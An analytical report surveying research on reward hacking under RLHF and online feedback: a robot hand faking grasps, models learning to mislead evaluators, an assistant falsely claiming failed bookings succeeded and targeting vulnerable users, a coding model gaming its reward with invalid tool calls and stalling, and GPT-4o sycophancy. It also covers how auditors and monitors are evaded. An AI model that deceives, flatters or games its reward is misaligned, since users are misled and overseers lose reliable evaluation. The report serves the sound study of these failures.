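Suppose the hand succeeds in 90% of its attempts to block the view and 30% of its attempts to grasp the object. If annotators can't tell a blocked view from a real grasp, the reward model gives 1 for either and 0 for a visible miss. Blocking the view then earns an average of 0.9 per attempt and grasping earns 0.3, so ordinary reinforcement learning makes blocking more common, even if the agent knows nothing about cameras or annotators. Fresh labels don't correct the error, because people still prefer an apparent grasp to a miss, and their comparisons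 of fake and real grasps favor neither on average.

The post describes a loop that keeps requesting feedback as the agent improves, so this seems to be a case of online collection. But the post gives no figures for this run, and one case can't show how common the problem is.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the same problem in text. One 7-billion-parameter model read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another model of that size wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python, who had 10 minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

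| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first case, evaluators' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programmer wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

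The researchers fixed each reward before training and had people judge the outputs only afterwards, so none of these labels were collected online. For programs, the reward didn't come from people, although the researchers had modelled it on the simple tests that their evaluators tended to write. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking during training causes the problem. But it does suggest that another round of labels might have helped little, since the same evaluators would now have approved many more of the wrong answers.

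When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF systematically makes models more indifferent to truth. It compares the behaviour of Llama models before and after RLHF, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned. Like Wen and colleagues' experiment, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels.

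### When the judge is part of the conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, collected new feedback in every round on conversations with the latest policy. This report calls this periodic collection. But language models played the users, and they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing two responses.

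In one setting, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give the assistant lower ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The starting model had received safety training and almost always behaved properly in this setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

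These users take part in the behaviour they judge, unlike an annotator watching Pong. Ordinary training can therefore reward the model directly for influencing them, even if the model never accounts for how their feedback will change its later training.

In conversations that resembled therapy, the model also learned to encourage harmful behaviour only among users who would reward it, even when they made up just 2% of users. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 90% of ordinary users and 10% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average reward of 0.884, and encouraging only the vulnerable 2% raises it to 0.900. That difference would be easy to miss in overall satisfaction, but the reward in conversations with vulnerable users rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so training strongly reinforces treating the two groups differently.

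The study had no real users, so these results depend on how the researchers simulated them. The researchers acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the targeting result matters as long as a small minority of real people would give such feedback.

Using a crowd of paid annotators partly protects the reward, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its response. It can still learn tricks that work on most people, but it can't tailor them to one person. Williams and colleagues note that this protection is weaker when annotators talk to the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

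### Encouragement that becomes a trap

An agent can also get stuck on a bad reward without deceiving anyone. Ibarz and colleagues found such "reward pits" when annotators favoured clips that seemed to show exploration.

Asking during training could corrupt the reward if, for example, annotators reward progress without penalising its reversal. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for approaching a door and 0 for walking away. An agent can then pace back and forth, collecting 1 on each approach, without ever opening the door. Pacing yields no net reward only if the penalty for walking away is as large as the reward for approaching.

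People gave these labels during training, which shows that fresh labels alone were not enough. Annotators saw only short clips, so they couldn't tell that the agent was repeatedly approaching the same door, and each new label favouring an approach could reinforce the behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations guided exploration more consistently.

### Forgetting old labels

Online collection can also undo a correction that worked. If annotators mark down a trick, the agent stops using it, and new clips no longer show it. A system that keeps only recent labels will eventually discard those that penalised the trick. The reward model may then score the trick more highly, and the agent may rediscover it.

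Suppose annotators penalise a trick at step 5 million of a run on Ibarz and colleagues' schedule. If the system kept only the latest 3,000 labels, as the 2017 Atari system did, it would discard the labels penalising the trick around step 26 million and train without them for almost half of the run. The reward model might continue to penalise the trick for longer, because its weights don't reset when a label is discarded. Neither Atari study tested how much its reward models forgot, so the size of this problem is unknown.

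Keeping every label, as Ibarz and colleagues did, preserves corrections but also old mistakes. If a better camera view reveals that earlier annotators approved fake grasps, their labels will keep training the reward model to reward fakes until someone removes or replaces those labels.

### Fresh feedback as a bug report

Online collection can also expose exploits, but only if annotators recognise them once they appear in enough clips. The best evidence that it helps is that Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting labels. Annotators couldn't recognise the robot hand's exploit, however, and in Williams and colleagues' experiments further rounds of feedback made the behaviour worse.

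Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they train the coding model in Cursor, a code editor, on real users' reactions. They release a new version as often as every five hours, so almost all the data come from the current policy. In a test against the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The data are reactions to single responses rather than preference labels, but the timing is close to online collection.

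The model learned at least two exploits. The system originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that every attempted exploit works like a bug report. But someone still has to act on the report. The engineers stopped the broken requests by counting them as failures, and they changed the reward function after noticing the decline in editing through monitoring. More feedback under the old rules did not solve either problem.

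The first exploit could also arise in preference systems that discard pairs marked "can't tell". If an agent's behaviour is too confusing to judge, the comparisons that include it are discarded, so annotators can't lower its reward.

### Showing annotators more

Another reply is that annotators make fewer mistakes if they can see more. OpenAI added thick white lines to the image of the robot hand so that people could judge depth, and this worked. In the booking example, showing users the tool's error message might be just as effective, though Williams and colleagues didn't test this.

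More context helps people less when it takes a lot of work to use. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passage, or could run the program on their own tests. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and still made more mistakes. One of the question-answering rewards was based on judgements from people with no time limit, but the model trained on it still became more misleading.

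Careful checking is also slow. At ten minutes each, 5,000 comparisons would take 833 hours instead of about five, and the agent may have changed many times before the answers arrive.

### A second group of judges

A separate group could audit the behaviour that the first group approved. Williams and colleagues tried this with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't reliably eliminate it. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling. Because the auditor filtered the training data, training could select behaviour that got past both the auditor and the users.

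Keeping the audit out of training avoids that problem, but the audit can still fail if it uses the wrong test. Williams and colleagues' harmful models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs from a model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

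People can also overrule an audit. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days.

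The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. But the votes may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it collected the votes while the new model was training, so this is weak evidence about online collection. It is better evidence about audits, because the trial measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

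An auditor needs information that the annotators didn't have. Wen and colleagues could identify incorrect programs because each problem came with an average of 34 tests, while evaluators who missed errors had written only three to five. Similarly, an auditor can use Pong's hidden score to check a preference-trained agent. But people usually use preferences because a task has no such score, so an auditor needs another way to check what the annotators couldn't see.
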